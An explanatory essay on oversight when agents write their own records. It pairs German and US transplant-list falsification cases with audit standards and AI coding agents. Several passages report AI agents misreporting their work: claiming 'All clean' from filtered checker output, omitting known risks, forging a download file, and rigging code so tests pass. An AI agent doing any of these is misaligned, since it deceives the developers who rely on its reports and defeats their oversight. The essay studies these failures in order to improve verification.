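# Overseeing agents that both act and write the records used to judge them

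## What goes wrong when an agent keeps its own record?

People who oversee work seldom watch it being done. Health authorities, companies and software developers mostly read records written afterwards, very often by the person who did the work. Auditors have long had rules for such records. The same difficulty now arises with AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a code editor or a web browser, because an agent usually writes the report on its own work.

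In Germany before 2012, donor livers went first to the patients in greatest danger, as ranked by the MELD score (Model for End-stage Liver Disease), which combined three clinical and laboratory values. The staff treating a patient could enter these values in the database of Eurotransplant, which allocates donor organs in Germany and several neighbouring countries. Staff at some hospitals entered false values. Zeier (2021) notes in *The Silence of Organizations* that few colleagues had the specialist knowledge to recognise false entries, and that the German Medical Association had no commission to check them until 2012.

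A coding agent, an AI agent that writes and changes software, might fix a bug and end with the words "all tests pass". A developer who did not follow the work may read nothing else before accepting it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe a similar real conversation in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, in which an agent ran a code checker and reported "All clean". The agent had filtered the checker's output down to a summary line saying that 236 files had been checked and no fixes applied. That line showed that the checker had run but not whether it had found problems, and a later check turned up a formatting error.

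In both cases, an agent (a party that acts for another) supplies the evidence that its principal (the party it acts for) uses to judge its work. Eurotransplant is the surgeon's principal, and the developer is the coding agent's. The surgeon also acts for the patient, which explains much of the temptation to misreport. A record is any entry, log, test result or report that the principal uses to judge the agent. A source document is the original evidence that the record should summarise, such as the laboratory printout or the raw output of the test run. Independent verification is a check based on evidence the agent could not write, alter or select.

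### From event to judgement

Somebody measures an event, and the measurement produces a source document. Somebody then turns that document into a record, and the principal uses the record to make a decision. The table shows who controls each step in both cases.

| Link | Liver patient | Who controls it | Code change | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | The liver is failing | The disease, and the doctors treating it | The new code works or does not | The coding agent, which wrote it |
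| Measurement | Analysis of a blood sample | Ward staff and the laboratory | A test run | The coding agent, which picks the tests and starts them |
| Source document | Laboratory printout | The laboratory, then the ward that files it | Raw output of the run | The test program, though the coding agent can filter what it prints |
| Record | Values in the database | The treating staff | The closing report | The coding agent |
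| Judgement | Place on the waiting list | Eurotransplant, by a fixed rule | Accepting or rejecting the change | The developer |

The principal controls only the bottom row. The surgeon's case at least involved a laboratory between the event and the report, with its own staff and normally its own copy of the result. A coding agent can handle every step from event to report without involving anyone else.

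Unlike a surgeon, an AI agent has a transcript, which is a step-by-step log of its messages, its tool calls and the outputs those tools return. The software that runs the model, called a harness, keeps this log. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world once the agent has stopped. An agent that books travel may end its transcript with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. The agent writes the messages in the transcript, while the tools produce the outputs, and only the outputs can count as source documents.

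### Four ways to mislead a principal

The simplest failure is a false entry. For example, a printout gives one blood value and a surgeon types a higher one into the record. Anyone who compares the record with the source document will find the discrepancy.

A report can leave out important information without containing a false sentence. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent repairing Django, a widely used framework for building websites. The agent noticed that, with certain custom user accounts, somebody who changed a password and then opened the site on another device could get a server error instead of a normal logout. Its progress reports never conveyed this risk, so a developer who read them had no reason to ask about it. Xu and colleagues write that a supervisor "cannot investigate a failure they were never told occurred". A report can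 also mention something but give too little detail. In another Django task, the report mentioned a test of the database shell but left out which two scripts the agent had written for it and what each one did.

Auditors treat false entries and omissions as separate problems. *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the PCAOB, which regulates audits of US public companies, lists "occurrence" (the transactions in the books really took place) and "completeness" (everything that belongs in the books is there) as different claims. To test occurrence, a checker starts from the record and looks for the source document behind it. Testing completeness goes the other way, from the source documents to the record, and is harder because the checker needs a full set of source documents and the agent may be the one supplying them.

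An agent can also alter the source document or forge one. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to download a file that could not be downloaded, then answer questions about it. Several models created a local file and presented it as the download. Checking the report against the file would not expose the deception, because the two agree. This is evidence tampering, as is deleting a failing test or editing a log. Ordinary audits are weak against it. The PCAOB's *AS 2401*, the companion standard on fraud, acknowledges that an audit rarely involves authenticating documents and that auditors are not trained as experts in doing so.

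Finally, an agent can take a real action only to improve the measurement. Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to get a failing test to pass, and the agent writes a function that returns the expected answer for the test's input and meaningless results for any other input. The test run and its output are genuine, and "all tests pass" describes them accurately.

The record is both accurate and complete only in the last case, the rigged function. A false entry contradicts its source document. A selective report is incomplete, even if every sentence in it is accurate, and *AS 2401* lists intentional omission alongside falsified accounts as a form of fraudulent reporting. A record based on a forged file matches the file but misstates what happened. With the rigged function, the record correctly reports that the test passed, but passing the test no longer shows that the code works. (If the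 agent had added "and the bug is fixed", that would have been a false entry.) Checking the record against its sources will not reveal that the function is rigged, so the principal needs a different measurement, such as a test on inputs the agent has not seen.

### Separation of duties

Accountants faced the problem of self-written records when handling cash, and they address it through separation of duties, which they call "segregation of duties". Whoever carries out an action should not also approve it, record it and check the record. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, makes this a standard control in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). Managers are to have different people authorise a transaction, record it, review it and handle any money or goods involved.

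The Washington State Auditor's *Segregation of Duties* (2019), a handbook for small local governments, shows the arrangement with four employees. Robert takes customers' cash and carries it to the bank. Angela keeps the accounting records. Michael checks that each day's deposit arrived whole and on time, and Beth signs checks and authorises transfers. Each split closes off a particular theft:

- **Holding from recording.** A cashier who can also adjust customers' accounts pockets a payment and then reduces what the customer appears to owe, so nobody chases the missing money.
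- **Holding from authorising.** A cashier who can void receipts or issue refunds takes the cash and cancels the sale that would have revealed it.
- **Holding from reconciling.** A cashier who compares the deposits with the books can pass over the one that never reached the bank. Somebody with no access to the cash can report the gap without incriminating themselves.

The handbook's own example separates recording and reconciling less strictly, since Angela records transactions and also reconciles the bank account. This is tolerable because she never handles customers' payments and Michael separately checks the deposits. The most important requirement is that the person who could profit from a false record cannot write it.

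Under this scheme, the asset in the surgeon's case was a place near the top of the list, which was worth a great deal. The people who wanted that place for their patients also made the entries, and nobody reconciled the entries against the printouts. For computer systems, GAO suggests that different people design, test and implement a new system. A coding agent that writes a change, tests it and merges it into the product does all three jobs.

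Separation has limits that its advocates acknowledge. Two employees can collude, so GAO concedes that separation cannot absolutely prevent fraud. A small office may not have four people, and the Washington handbook's alternative is an independent reviewer, perhaps an elected official or someone from a neighbouring government. Separation also would not help with the rigged function, because an honest tester running the same test would record the same pass.

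A reviewer also needs reliable evidence. *AS 1105* generally ranks evidence from an independent source above the company's own. It also ranks evidence the auditor obtains directly above second-hand evidence, and originals above copies. Asking the staff is never sufficient by itself. When electronic information written by an outsider reaches the auditor through the company, the auditor must test whether the company modified it, or test the controls meant to prevent that. The code checker's output in the "All clean" case was this kind of evidence, because an outside program wrote it and the agent decided which line to keep. Independent verification would have meant rerunning the checker, which auditors call reperformance, and reading the full output.

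### Error and falsification

An agent falsifies a record when it enters something that it knows, or has the evidence to know, is untrue. This includes an agent that had the relevant printout available but did not care what was on it. A mistyped digit is still an honest error.

US rules on health research make a similar distinction. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Research misconduct* (2024), falsification is misconduct and honest error is not. Recklessness, which falls between the two, is also misconduct. According to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings*, the rule defines recklessness as acting "with indifference to a known risk" of falsification.

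Such distinctions are hard for the principal to apply. Suppose two identical entries in the waiting-list database are too high by the same amount. In one case, the laboratory swapped two blood samples and the surgeon copied the printout faithfully. In the other, the surgeon invented the number. Eurotransplant can't tell them apart from the entries, because the cases differ only in what happened before the data reached it. A checker with the laboratory printouts could clear the surgeon who copied faithfully, but a mismatch between printout and entry wouldn't show whether someone had slipped or lied. A run of entries would help more than a single one, because typing errors should fall in both directions, while falsified values should tend to favour the agent.

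Auditors have the same trouble, even with far better access. *AS 2401* distinguishes fraud from error mainly by intent, but notes in a footnote that intent is often difficult to determine. A missing contract may be a sign of fraud, or someone may have misfiled it. The auditor therefore looks for material misstatements whatever their cause, but *AS 2401* warns that procedures that catch errors may not catch fraud. That seems right, because people who commit fraud may also falsify the supporting documents, which people who make honest mistakes have no reason to do.

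With an AI agent it is less clear still what intent would amount to, and researchers have mostly defined the problem without it. Guo and colleagues use a function Φ that returns 1 if a task counts as a success and 0 if it counts as a failure. It can be applied to what the agent did, the trajectory τ, or to its final report R, in each case against the user's goal g. They speak of "agentic upward deception" when

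Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

Since Φ takes only the values 0 and 1, this holds exactly when the report reads as a success and the work was a failure. Despite the word "deception", the inequality doesn't depend on motive. It also misses a false detail in the report of a job that went well. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) cover that gap in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* by checking whether the agent's final response claims work that its own transcript contradicts, such as reading a file it never opened, whether or not the finished product is any good. They call this overclaiming. Here, an overclaim means, more broadly, any statement by an AI agent that its work achieved more than its own evidence shows, whatever the cause.

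In one case that Yang and colleagues collected, an agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". The request that the developer wanted to update had not changed. The agent may have lost track of the destination, or it may have written "Done" without checking, and the developer would have read the same word either way. The transcript can show that the delivery failed and what evidence the agent had when it wrote the report, but it often won't show why the agent wrote it.

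## How were transplant waiting-list records falsified?

Eurotransplant never examines the patients it ranks. Its allocation algorithm uses only the data that hospitals supply, as Verrel points out in *Manipulationen in der Transplantationsmedizin* (2020). Verrel is a criminal lawyer at the University of Bonn who sat for years on the commission that audits German transplant centres. An auditor who looked only at Eurotransplant's decisions would have found that it applied the rules correctly, even though the data were false.

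### What a false claim of dialysis was worth

Emergencies aside, a liver patient's place on the list depended mainly on the MELD score, which estimates the risk of dying within three months without a transplant. The standard formula uses the natural logarithm (ln) of three blood values:

MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Bilirubin is a pigment that builds up when the liver stops clearing it. INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine is a waste product that rises when the kidneys fail. Bilirubin and creatinine are measured in milligrams per decilitre. Any value below 1 counts as 1, and creatinine above 4.0 counts as 4.0.

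For a patient with a bilirubin of 3, an INR of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1.0, bilirubin contributes 4.15 points and INR contributes 4.54. Creatinine contributes nothing, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. Adding the constant brings the total to 15.1, which rounds to 15.

Under the standard dialysis rule, a patient who has had dialysis at least twice in the past week gets a creatinine value of 4.0, whatever the laboratory measured. The rule exists because dialysis removes creatinine from the blood, so the measured value makes failing kidneys look healthier than they are. But if a doctor falsely reports that the patient above is on dialysis, creatinine contributes 13.3 points and the score rises to 28.

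The dialysis claim was the most convenient single entry to falsify. To gain the same 13 points from bilirubin alone, the doctor would have to enter about 100 instead of 3, which no liver specialist would believe. Entering an INR of 4.9 instead of 1.5 would also add 13 points, but it would not match the laboratory's printout. The dialysis claim left all three blood values accurate, so a checker who compared them with the printouts would have found nothing wrong. The checker would have had to ask for the dialysis session records to discover that there were none. The false claim also added the most points for patients whose kidneys worked. Someone whose creatinine was already 2.0 would gain only about 7 points.

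### Göttingen and Leipzig

An anonymous tip led the audit commission to the university hospital in Göttingen, and the case became public in the summer of 2012. The first press reports described 25 suspicious liver transplants. According to Zeier, prosecutors later concentrated on 26 of the 91 cases from 2010 and 2011, and accused two doctors of manipulating patients' charts so that the patients would receive livers early. The methods included false reports of dialysis. Attention soon spread to the transplant programme in Regensburg. Doctors at the university hospital in Leipzig had falsely listed 37 or 38 liver patients (accounts differ) as being on dialysis.

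Each of these false entries helped a patient who was usually very sick, but it also moved someone else down the list, because the supply of livers did not change. The patients who lost their places were mostly at other hospitals, and neither they nor their doctors had any way of knowing.

### What the auditors found

The commission responded by inspecting every transplant centre in Germany, beginning with operations from 2010 to 2012. Most of these took place before the scandal broke, so this first round is the best evidence of what doctors did when they thought nobody would check the data their hospitals sent.

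The inspectors, who included organ specialists and lawyers, drew a sample of transplants at each centre and gave the centre short notice. They compared the data Eurotransplant had received with the original treatment records. Hahn, whose doctoral thesis Verrel supervised, analysed the commission's internal reports on 61 liver, heart and lung programmes, covering 2,153 transplants. According to Verrel's summary of the results, the commission found systematic violations in 23% of the programmes and in almost 19% of the cases.

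| Organ | Programmes inspected | Programmes with systematic violations | Typical problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 24 | 5 | Invented dialysis, wrong number or size of tumours, ignored alcohol rule |
| Heart | 23 | 5 | Wrong dose or duration of heart drugs |
| Lung | 14 | 4 | Misleading blood tests and walking tests, overstated need for oxygen |

The commission used the term "systematic" to distinguish falsification from error, which was difficult to do. Inspectors attributed a transposed digit in a laboratory value to oversight, and some other breaches to carelessness. They classed violations as deliberate partly because of their number, but above all they looked for discrepancies between the reported data and the treatment records, and for signs that someone had doctored the treatment records. This seems a reasonable way to infer intent from documents, but it remains an inference. Hahn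 also found that the inspection teams had not always agreed on what counted as a violation.

The 19% is also not the share of German transplant patients with false data. Hahn left out kidney and pancreas programmes because the inspectors had found no irregularities there, so the share across all organs was lower. A considerable part of the complaints about liver programmes concerned a rule that patients must have abstained from alcohol for six months before joining the list, which a hospital could break without misstating any value. In other cases the hospital had departed from a threshold that appeared in Eurotransplant's manual but not in the official guidelines. The inspectors may also have missed some falsification, because a well-forged treatment record would have matched the data sent to Eurotransplant.

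### Hearts, lungs and altered originals

Heart patients had no equivalent of the MELD score. Their priority depended partly on their treatment, particularly the dose and duration of inotropes, drugs that make a weak heart beat more strongly. A patient on enough of them could obtain "high urgency" status, which put them ahead of everyone without it. Hearts were so scarce that patients without the status could expect a very long wait. False statements about these drugs were the most common problem in the heart programmes.

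One heart centre gave the drugs only intermittently and did not disclose this. When the inspectors objected, the centre argued that continuous treatment was medically outdated and that only Eurotransplant's manual specified the required duration. The legal argument about the manual had some force, but the medical one is hard to believe because the treatment intervals coincided exactly with the deadlines for renewing high-urgency status.

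In lung programmes, doctors could make a patient look sicker by changing how they took a measurement. Lung patients' priority depended partly on blood gas tests, which show how much oxygen the blood carries. The result is worse if staff take a patient who permanently needs oxygen off the supply before the test, or test during exertion. It is also worse if they draw the sample from a vein instead of an artery, because venous blood has already given up much of its oxygen. The laboratory still analyses the sample correctly, so comparing the record with the printout wouldn't reveal the problem. An inspector would have to find out how staff took the sample, and the printout might not show that.

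Some centres offered explanations. One said its poor blood gas values came from an "oxygen deprivation therapy" meant to stimulate breathing, not from venous blood. Verrel thinks such claims sound far-fetched even to a layman.

Inspectors also found tampering with evidence, most often in lung programmes. Intensive-care charts that hospitals had sent to Eurotransplant differed from the originals on the ward. Elsewhere, somebody appeared to have blacked out parts of the originals or changed them afterwards. Some heart programmes had similar discrepancies in the records of drug doses and durations. At one lung centre, the originals for several patients had disappeared. The centre provided incomplete copies, and the inspectors could not establish from these whether the patients had been as ill as reported. Prosecutors opened an investigation into the missing files in 2016, and Verrel knew of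 no result four years later.

Inspectors could show that an entry was false if the centre's original records were intact, but if the originals were missing, they could show only that nobody could support the entry. That is a weaker finding, even though the conduct behind it may have been worse.

### Why colleagues and auditors missed it

The doctors responsible had direct access to the database, and few of their colleagues could read their entries. Zeier, a kidney specialist who heads a department at Heidelberg University Hospital, thinks the doctors knew how weak the controls were.

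Some colleagues noticed or suspected manipulation. Zeier recalls that rumours had circulated at the German Transplant Association's annual meeting for a year or two before the scandal. But hospital departments were steeply hierarchical. Research by the sociologist Markus Pohlmann and his team, which Zeier cites, found that employees tended to follow the head of department rather than the official guidelines. If the head of the programme entered the data, the rest of the staff did not dare to object. The hospitals had no ombudsman or whistleblowing system that would have let staff bypass the programme head, and no internal guidelines on what was allowed.

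Oversight from outside the hospitals was also limited. The politicians who wrote Germany's transplant law had worried about Eurotransplant and the foundation that coordinates organ donation, and had not thought of the hospitals as a weak point. Contrary to Zeier's account, the German Medical Association had a commission before 2012, but Verrel says that it investigated individual cases only when something aroused suspicion and did not routinely inspect centres. It therefore depended on people reporting their suspicions, and the few who could do so mostly worked for the doctors concerned.

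### Why the doctors did it

There is not much evidence that money was the motive, although it was the obvious suspicion. Zeier says financial benefits to surgeons, physicians or hospitals usually could not be demonstrated, and that payments barely cover the cost of a transplant. Hahn found no sign in the commission's reports that doctors had favoured privately insured patients, as one might expect if they had been selling places. Children and adolescents did not receive preference either.

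Zeier considers the shortage of organs the most important cause. Doctors who look after dying patients every day are under great pressure to save them, and the allocation rules added to their frustration. Because the sickest patients came first, those with a better prognosis had to wait until they were ill enough to qualify, by which time they could be worse candidates for surgery.

Ambition also mattered, because transplant centres competed for specialists and prestige, and a large programme helped its director's career and attracted research funding. A centre needs a trained team and laboratories whether it treats a handful of patients a year or several dozen, so each additional transplant makes the programme more economical. A hospital could therefore benefit financially from higher numbers even if no surgeon received anything for a particular liver, which makes Zeier's account of the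 money less clear-cut.

Zeier's explanation comes from inside the profession and is sympathetic to it. Compassion and ambition would both have led a surgeon to make the same false entry, and the records do not show which one did. Bribery was not needed, so a hospital that checked its surgeons for suspicious payments would probably have found nothing.

### The acquittal

Prosecutors charged the Göttingen surgeon with attempted homicide, arguing that pushing his own patients up the list endangered those they overtook. The trial court acquitted him, and in June 2017 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, upheld the acquittal, holding that he had lacked the necessary intent. The legislature made falsifying allocation data a specific offence only after the scandal.

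The Federal Court also had doubts about the alcohol rule, which then excluded anyone who had not abstained for six months, even patients who would die before the six months were up. Verrel agrees that this was unconstitutional. Some legal scholars go much further and argue that parliament could not lawfully leave the allocation guidelines to the Medical Association at all. If they are right, it is hard to say which valid rule the surgeon broke. Verrel replies that striking down every guideline would leave no rules for distributing scarce and vital organs. The Federal Court was closer to Verrel's view, treating the guidelines as a form of executive rule-making that was binding in principle.

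Verrel nevertheless finds the confirmation of the acquittal far from convincing, mainly because of the court's reasoning on intent, to which other criminal lawyers also object. Under German law, it is enough that a defendant recognised that a death was possible and accepted it, even without wanting anyone to die. Transplant surgeons know especially well that people die on waiting lists and that a liver given to one patient is unavailable to the next.

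Homicide charges were arguably a poor fit, because homicide law is built around a victim, and the victim of a false entry in a ranking is hard to identify. The patient ranked directly below might have received another liver the following day, or might have been too ill for surgery. Proving that a surgeon foresaw and accepted a particular person's death is much harder than proving that the surgeon lied about dialysis. The lie itself was the better thing to prosecute, but German law had no offence that covered it.

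Other cases ended in much the same way. Munich prosecutors dropped an investigation of doctors at a heart centre in January 2017, and proceedings against a transplant doctor in Essen, who had spent time in custody, also ended without a trial. Verrel, who is not neutral about the commission's work, concludes that its findings had almost no consequences in criminal law. However, *Manipulation of the Organ Allocation System Waitlist Priority*, a 2018 ethics paper from the US transplant network OPTN, states that the German affair led to "multiple convictions". Verrel's account, which is more detailed and closer to the events, mentions none. The ethics paper also reports that organ donation in Germany fell by 20 to 40 percent after the scandal. If the scandal caused even part of that fall, it harmed many more patients than the false entries had displaced.

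### The Houston indictment

In Germany, doctors falsified records to get organs for their patients. US prosecutors allege that a surgeon in Houston made false entries that prevented his patients from receiving organs.

John Stevenson Bynon Jr. directed abdominal transplantation at Memorial Hermann, a large Houston hospital. In January 2026 a federal grand jury indicted him on five counts of making false statements in health care matters. In *Houston transplant doctor indicted for making false statements in patients' medical records* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas alleges that he made his patients "functionally ineligible" for a donor liver while they remained on the waiting list. According to the indictment, the patients, their families and other members of the care team did not know. Medicare, the public insurer for older and disabled Americans, kept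 paying for care as if the patients could receive liver offers.

The entries at issue are the donor acceptance criteria, which specify which donors a hospital will consider for a patient. Law&Crime's *'Toying with them'* recounts reporting by The New York Times that some patients at Memorial Hermann were listed as accepting only donors of impossible ages and weights, in one case a toddler weighing 300 pounds. Because no such donor exists, the matching system would never make an offer, but anyone who looked up the patient would see them listed as active.

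The indictment covers five patients between March 2023 and March 2024. The Independent's *Houston doctor indicted on charges he falsified records* reports that one was allegedly ineligible for about 149 days and died in February 2024. Another was ineligible for about 69 days and died during transplant surgery. A third, who needed a liver urgently, died two days after the alleged false entry. The remaining two received transplants at other hospitals. The fact that three patients died does not establish that the entries caused their deaths, and the charges are for false statements, not homicide. Prosecutors have not given a motive.

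Bynon has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer says that everything he did was lawful and in good faith. ABC13's *Former surgeon accused of altering patient records says he did it* (2026) describes a motion to dismiss the case in which he acknowledges changing the criteria for the five patients. He says that they were not healthy enough for a transplant and that he kept them on the active list until they improved. He also says in the motion that this was consistent with guidance issued during the COVID-19 pandemic by the United Network for Organ Sharing, which maintains the organ database. The charges were still pending on 18 August 2026, when *Former Memorial Hermann transplant physician accused of falsifying patient records* (Parker, Saavedra and Martinez, 2026) reported that he was due back in federal court two days later.

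An acceptance criterion expresses a surgeon's decision about which organs to take, so it can't be checked against a treatment log or laboratory printout the way a record of dialysis can. The defence can argue that the entries carried out a medical judgement. The prosecution's case is that they were false because they presented patients as candidates for an organ when no organ could reach them. US hospitals can mark a patient as temporarily inactive, which would have openly shown colleagues that no offers would come. A jury may have to decide why someone would enter impossible criteria instead.

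If the allegations are true, the case also shows that auditors can't always predict falsification from self-interest. An auditor in Germany would have looked for patients whose records made them seem sicker than they were. That search would have found nothing in Houston, where the alleged entries reduced patients' chances of a transplant and no one has identified how the surgeon would have gained.

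### When the entry is true

Doctors can also raise a patient's priority without writing anything false. If a surgeon in Göttingen had really put a patient with working kidneys on dialysis twice in one week, the patient's MELD score would still have risen to 28, and the treatment log would have confirmed the dialysis.

The OPTN ethics paper addresses this practice, which it defines as treatment that is not medically required and that doctors start, continue or intensify solely to raise a patient's priority. It treats false reporting as a separate and more blatant kind of manipulation. Escalated treatment is closer to the coding agent's rigged function, where the test was also reported accurately.

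Hearts are the main example, because US rules have long used the intensity of a heart patient's treatment to measure how ill they are. When the rules gave higher priority to patients who were monitored with a catheter in the pulmonary artery and received a continuous infusion of inotropes, doctors began using these catheters more. The catheters can damage blood vessels, and some patients could then no longer have one. Their damaged vessels became a common reason for requesting top priority as an exception.

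A 2018 rule change produced a similar response. The new system had six tiers instead of three, and put patients with an intra-aortic balloon pump, a temporary device that helps the heart pump blood, in the second-highest tier. Patients with a durable implanted pump dropped to the fourth. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of patients supported with a balloon pump while they waited rose from 7.0% to 24.9%. Balloon pumps can reduce the blood supply to the abdominal organs, and longer use is associated with more bleeding.

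Anagnostides and colleagues call this kind of manipulation "rampant". The jump is strong evidence that doctors responded to the rule, since patients' hearts can't have changed that much in so short a time. It is much weaker evidence of how many pumps were unnecessary, because many of these patients needed some mechanical support. A doctor choosing between two defensible devices might reasonably have picked the one that also shortened the wait. The OPTN paper says no study had measured how common manipulation was.

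There is better evidence that competition plays a part. Before the United States adopted MELD, liver patients in intensive care got higher priority. The OPTN paper cites a study that found hospitals used intensive care more in areas with more competing transplant centres, although their patients were no sicker. In the late 1990s, authorities alleged that three Chicago hospitals had falsely reported liver patients as critically ill and kept them in intensive care to move them up the list. The hospitals denied wrongdoing but paid financial penalties. If the allegation was right, the patients really were in intensive care, but the stated reason for it was false.

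Doctors who escalate treatment can argue that they owe loyalty to the patient in front of them, who will wait longer if other hospitals escalate and they don't. The OPTN paper takes this defence seriously but rejects it, because the list is close to zero-sum and shortening one person's wait lengthens another's. Escalation leaves the record accurate, but it exposes the patient to medical risk that a false entry does not. An invented dialysis session carries no medical risk for the patient who supposedly had it, while a real balloon pump or an unneeded ventilator can injure or kill.

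Unnecessary treatment given to raise a patient's priority is also much harder to police than a false record. The record will match the ward's files, so an inspector must argue with a specialist about whether the treatment was necessary. US clinicians already have to justify the devices that raise priority with physiological measurements, but Anagnostides and colleagues think this leaves too much room for gaming. They would base priority more on patient characteristics that doctors cannot alter. US liver allocation moved in that direction when the MELD score replaced intensive care with blood values in setting priority, although it still counted dialysis, which doctors order.

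## Did audits and separate data entry stop the falsification in Germany?

On 27 August 2012, weeks after the Göttingen case became public, Germany's health minister agreed on new controls with the insurers, the hospitals, Eurotransplant and others. Parliament added a criminal offence in June 2013. The main changes protect different steps in the process between the patient's illness and Eurotransplant's decision.

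| Change | What it involves | Link it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Transplant conference | Doctors from several disciplines decide jointly who joins the list | The record, as the hospital creates it |
| Routine audits | Inspectors check every centre at least once every three years, without needing a suspicion | The record, by comparison with the source documents |
| Confidential reporting office | Staff, patients and others can report irregularities, anonymously if they wish | Anything a colleague can see, including how staff took a measurement |
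| Published audit reports | Anyone can read the findings, which name the hospital | No single link, but a hospital has more to lose |
| Criminal offence | The law bans false collection, documentation or transmission of data on a patient's health, and punishes intentional breaches | Measurement, source document and record |

The conference comes closest to the accountants' separation of duties. The rule, quoted in the lecture *Regelverstöße in der Transplantationsmedizin und die Folgen* (Verrel, 2013), requires at least one member to come from a medical discipline not directly involved in transplants. It also requires the members to sign each listing and makes them responsible for everything the hospital reports to Eurotransplant. A surgeon can therefore no longer list a patient alone, but a colleague who signs a listing has not necessarily looked at the dialysis log behind it.

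A hospital could go further by separating data entry from treatment, for example by having transplant coordinators enter the values instead of the patient's doctors. Verrel's list of the reforms includes no national rule requiring this, although individual hospitals may have made the change themselves. The conference rule, as quoted there, specifies who is responsible for the data but not who enters it. Separate data entry is therefore hard to credit with what happened next. A coordinator would also still work for the same hospital, and would copy any false value from a falsified chart.

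### How an audit works

Two linked bodies, the Prüfungskommission and the Überwachungskommission, run the system on behalf of the national associations of doctors, hospitals and insurers. The Prüfungskommission audits the transplant centres. The procedure below comes from the two commissions' annual report, the *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024/2025*.

1. The commission puts together a team, usually two medical experts and one lawyer, under one of its own members. Some inspectors work in transplant medicine themselves, but they may not inspect their own hospital.
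2. The hospital typically gets two weeks' notice of a visit. The state ministry may send an observer, and often declines.
3. The team draws a sample of the patients who received organs in a three-year period. At small programmes it may examine all of them. At the largest heart and liver programmes it examines about 20, and at most kidney programmes 10.
4. Inspectors compare the patients' files with what the hospital told Eurotransplant. They also check whether each patient met the listing rules and whether the conference approved the listing first.
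5. The responsible doctors and the hospital's management see the commission's report and can contest it. The final version goes to the state authorities and the regional medical chamber, and to prosecutors if the commission suspects a crime.

The commission cannot punish anyone itself, as Verrel points out, but it can extend an inspection. At Rostock's liver programme, inspectors planned to look at 17 of 35 patients from 2019 to 2021. They could not settle some of the tumour cases on the first day, so they brought in a radiologist, asked the hospital for the original scans and obtained further documents from Eurotransplant. They eventually examined all 35 patients, and then another 19 from later years. Scans and Eurotransplant's own copies are better evidence than a hospital's summary because they are much harder for a surgeon to alter.

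Many audits are less thorough than that. Inspectors visited 29 of the 58 programmes in the 2024/2025 report and audited the other 29 in writing. In a written audit, the hospital assembles the evidence itself, and no outsider checks its files on site. Münster's lung programme, which had carried out four transplants in three years, received a request for documents on 23 August 2024 and supplied them on 4 September. The team reviewed them in October.

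### The fall in violations

In the audits of 2010–2012 transplants, inspectors found systematic violations in 14 of the 61 heart, liver and lung programmes that Hahn analysed. In 2018 the Prüfungskommission und Überwachungskommission were still reporting systematic irregularities, in Cologne's heart programme and Frankfurt's liver programme, and they informed prosecutors. Verrel also mentions a heart centre in Hesse where inspectors objected to the drug treatment of patients between 2013 and 2015.

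In 2020, Verrel wrote that what was then the latest report, on transplants from 2016 to 2018, contained no systematic violations or manipulation. The 2024/2025 report, the latest available in early December 2026, mostly covers transplants from 2019 to 2021. Inspectors examined 914 patient files and recorded no violations in any programme.

According to a footnote, the column with the zeros counts only systematic violations or manipulation of patient data that led the commission to notify prosecutors. A hospital can break the listing rules repeatedly, and draw severe criticism for it, without appearing in that column.

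The case of Regensburg's heart programme concerned high-urgency status for heart patients. To qualify on grounds of weak circulation, a patient had to depend on drugs called inotropes. Doctors generally had to show this by measuring the heart's output through a catheter after the patient had been on the drugs for at least 48 hours, or 72 under later rules. For 22 of the 40 patients listed on these grounds, Regensburg's doctors had usually taken the measurement before giving the drugs or too soon afterwards. Such a measurement shows that the heart is weak, but not that it stays weak under treatment.

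Urgent patients could wait in a partner hospital nearby, provided a doctor from the transplant centre saw them every week. The Regensburg centre said its doctors had visited every two weeks and produced a duty roster as proof. The roster recorded planned visits, so the inspectors could not tell from it whether any had taken place.

The commission concluded that Regensburg had disregarded the rules systematically, and in part deliberately, across all three audit periods from 2016 to early 2024. It feared that the centre had gained an advantage over hospitals that followed the rules. But it accepted that in each disputed case, either the centre had told Eurotransplant nothing untrue or the patient's condition had medically justified a transplant. The table therefore counts all 61 transplants in its three rows for Regensburg hearts as free of violations.

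Regensburg also undermines the clean result for 2016–2018, because inspectors did not start examining the centre's 31 heart transplants from those years until January 2023, almost three years after Verrel wrote. That result was correct for the programmes the commission had covered by then.

The commission also found many less dramatic problems. Only half of the 16 heart programmes had registrations that were mostly in order, and some of the others had serious deficiencies in their requests for urgent status. At Rostock, the commission counted 48 departures from the rules among the 35 liver patients. It had the impression that the breaches were systematic, but not that data had been manipulated. Several hospitals had listed patients without a properly constituted conference, and at Berlin's heart centre, the minutes of one conference were dated after the listing they were supposed to authorise.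 The conferences were a reform meant to stop doctors from acting alone, but in some places they had evidently become a formality.

In the commissions' press release, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024/2025 der Überwachungskommission und der Prüfungskommission* (2025), the chair of the Prüfungskommission says the audits found no sign of manipulation or systematic violations. The full report rules out only systematic violations "in the sense of manipulation". The chair's statement omits that qualification, which makes it hard to reconcile with the findings on Regensburg.

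Still, doctors in Göttingen invented dialysis sessions, whereas those in Regensburg, according to the commission, sent requests that did not meet the criteria. Some of these requests described the patient correctly and were still accepted. The commission thought Eurotransplant should have turned several of them down. It also found shortcomings in how Eurotransplant reviewed requests, especially for hearts. In those cases, better records would not have helped, because the failure was in how the requests were judged.

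### Slips or lies

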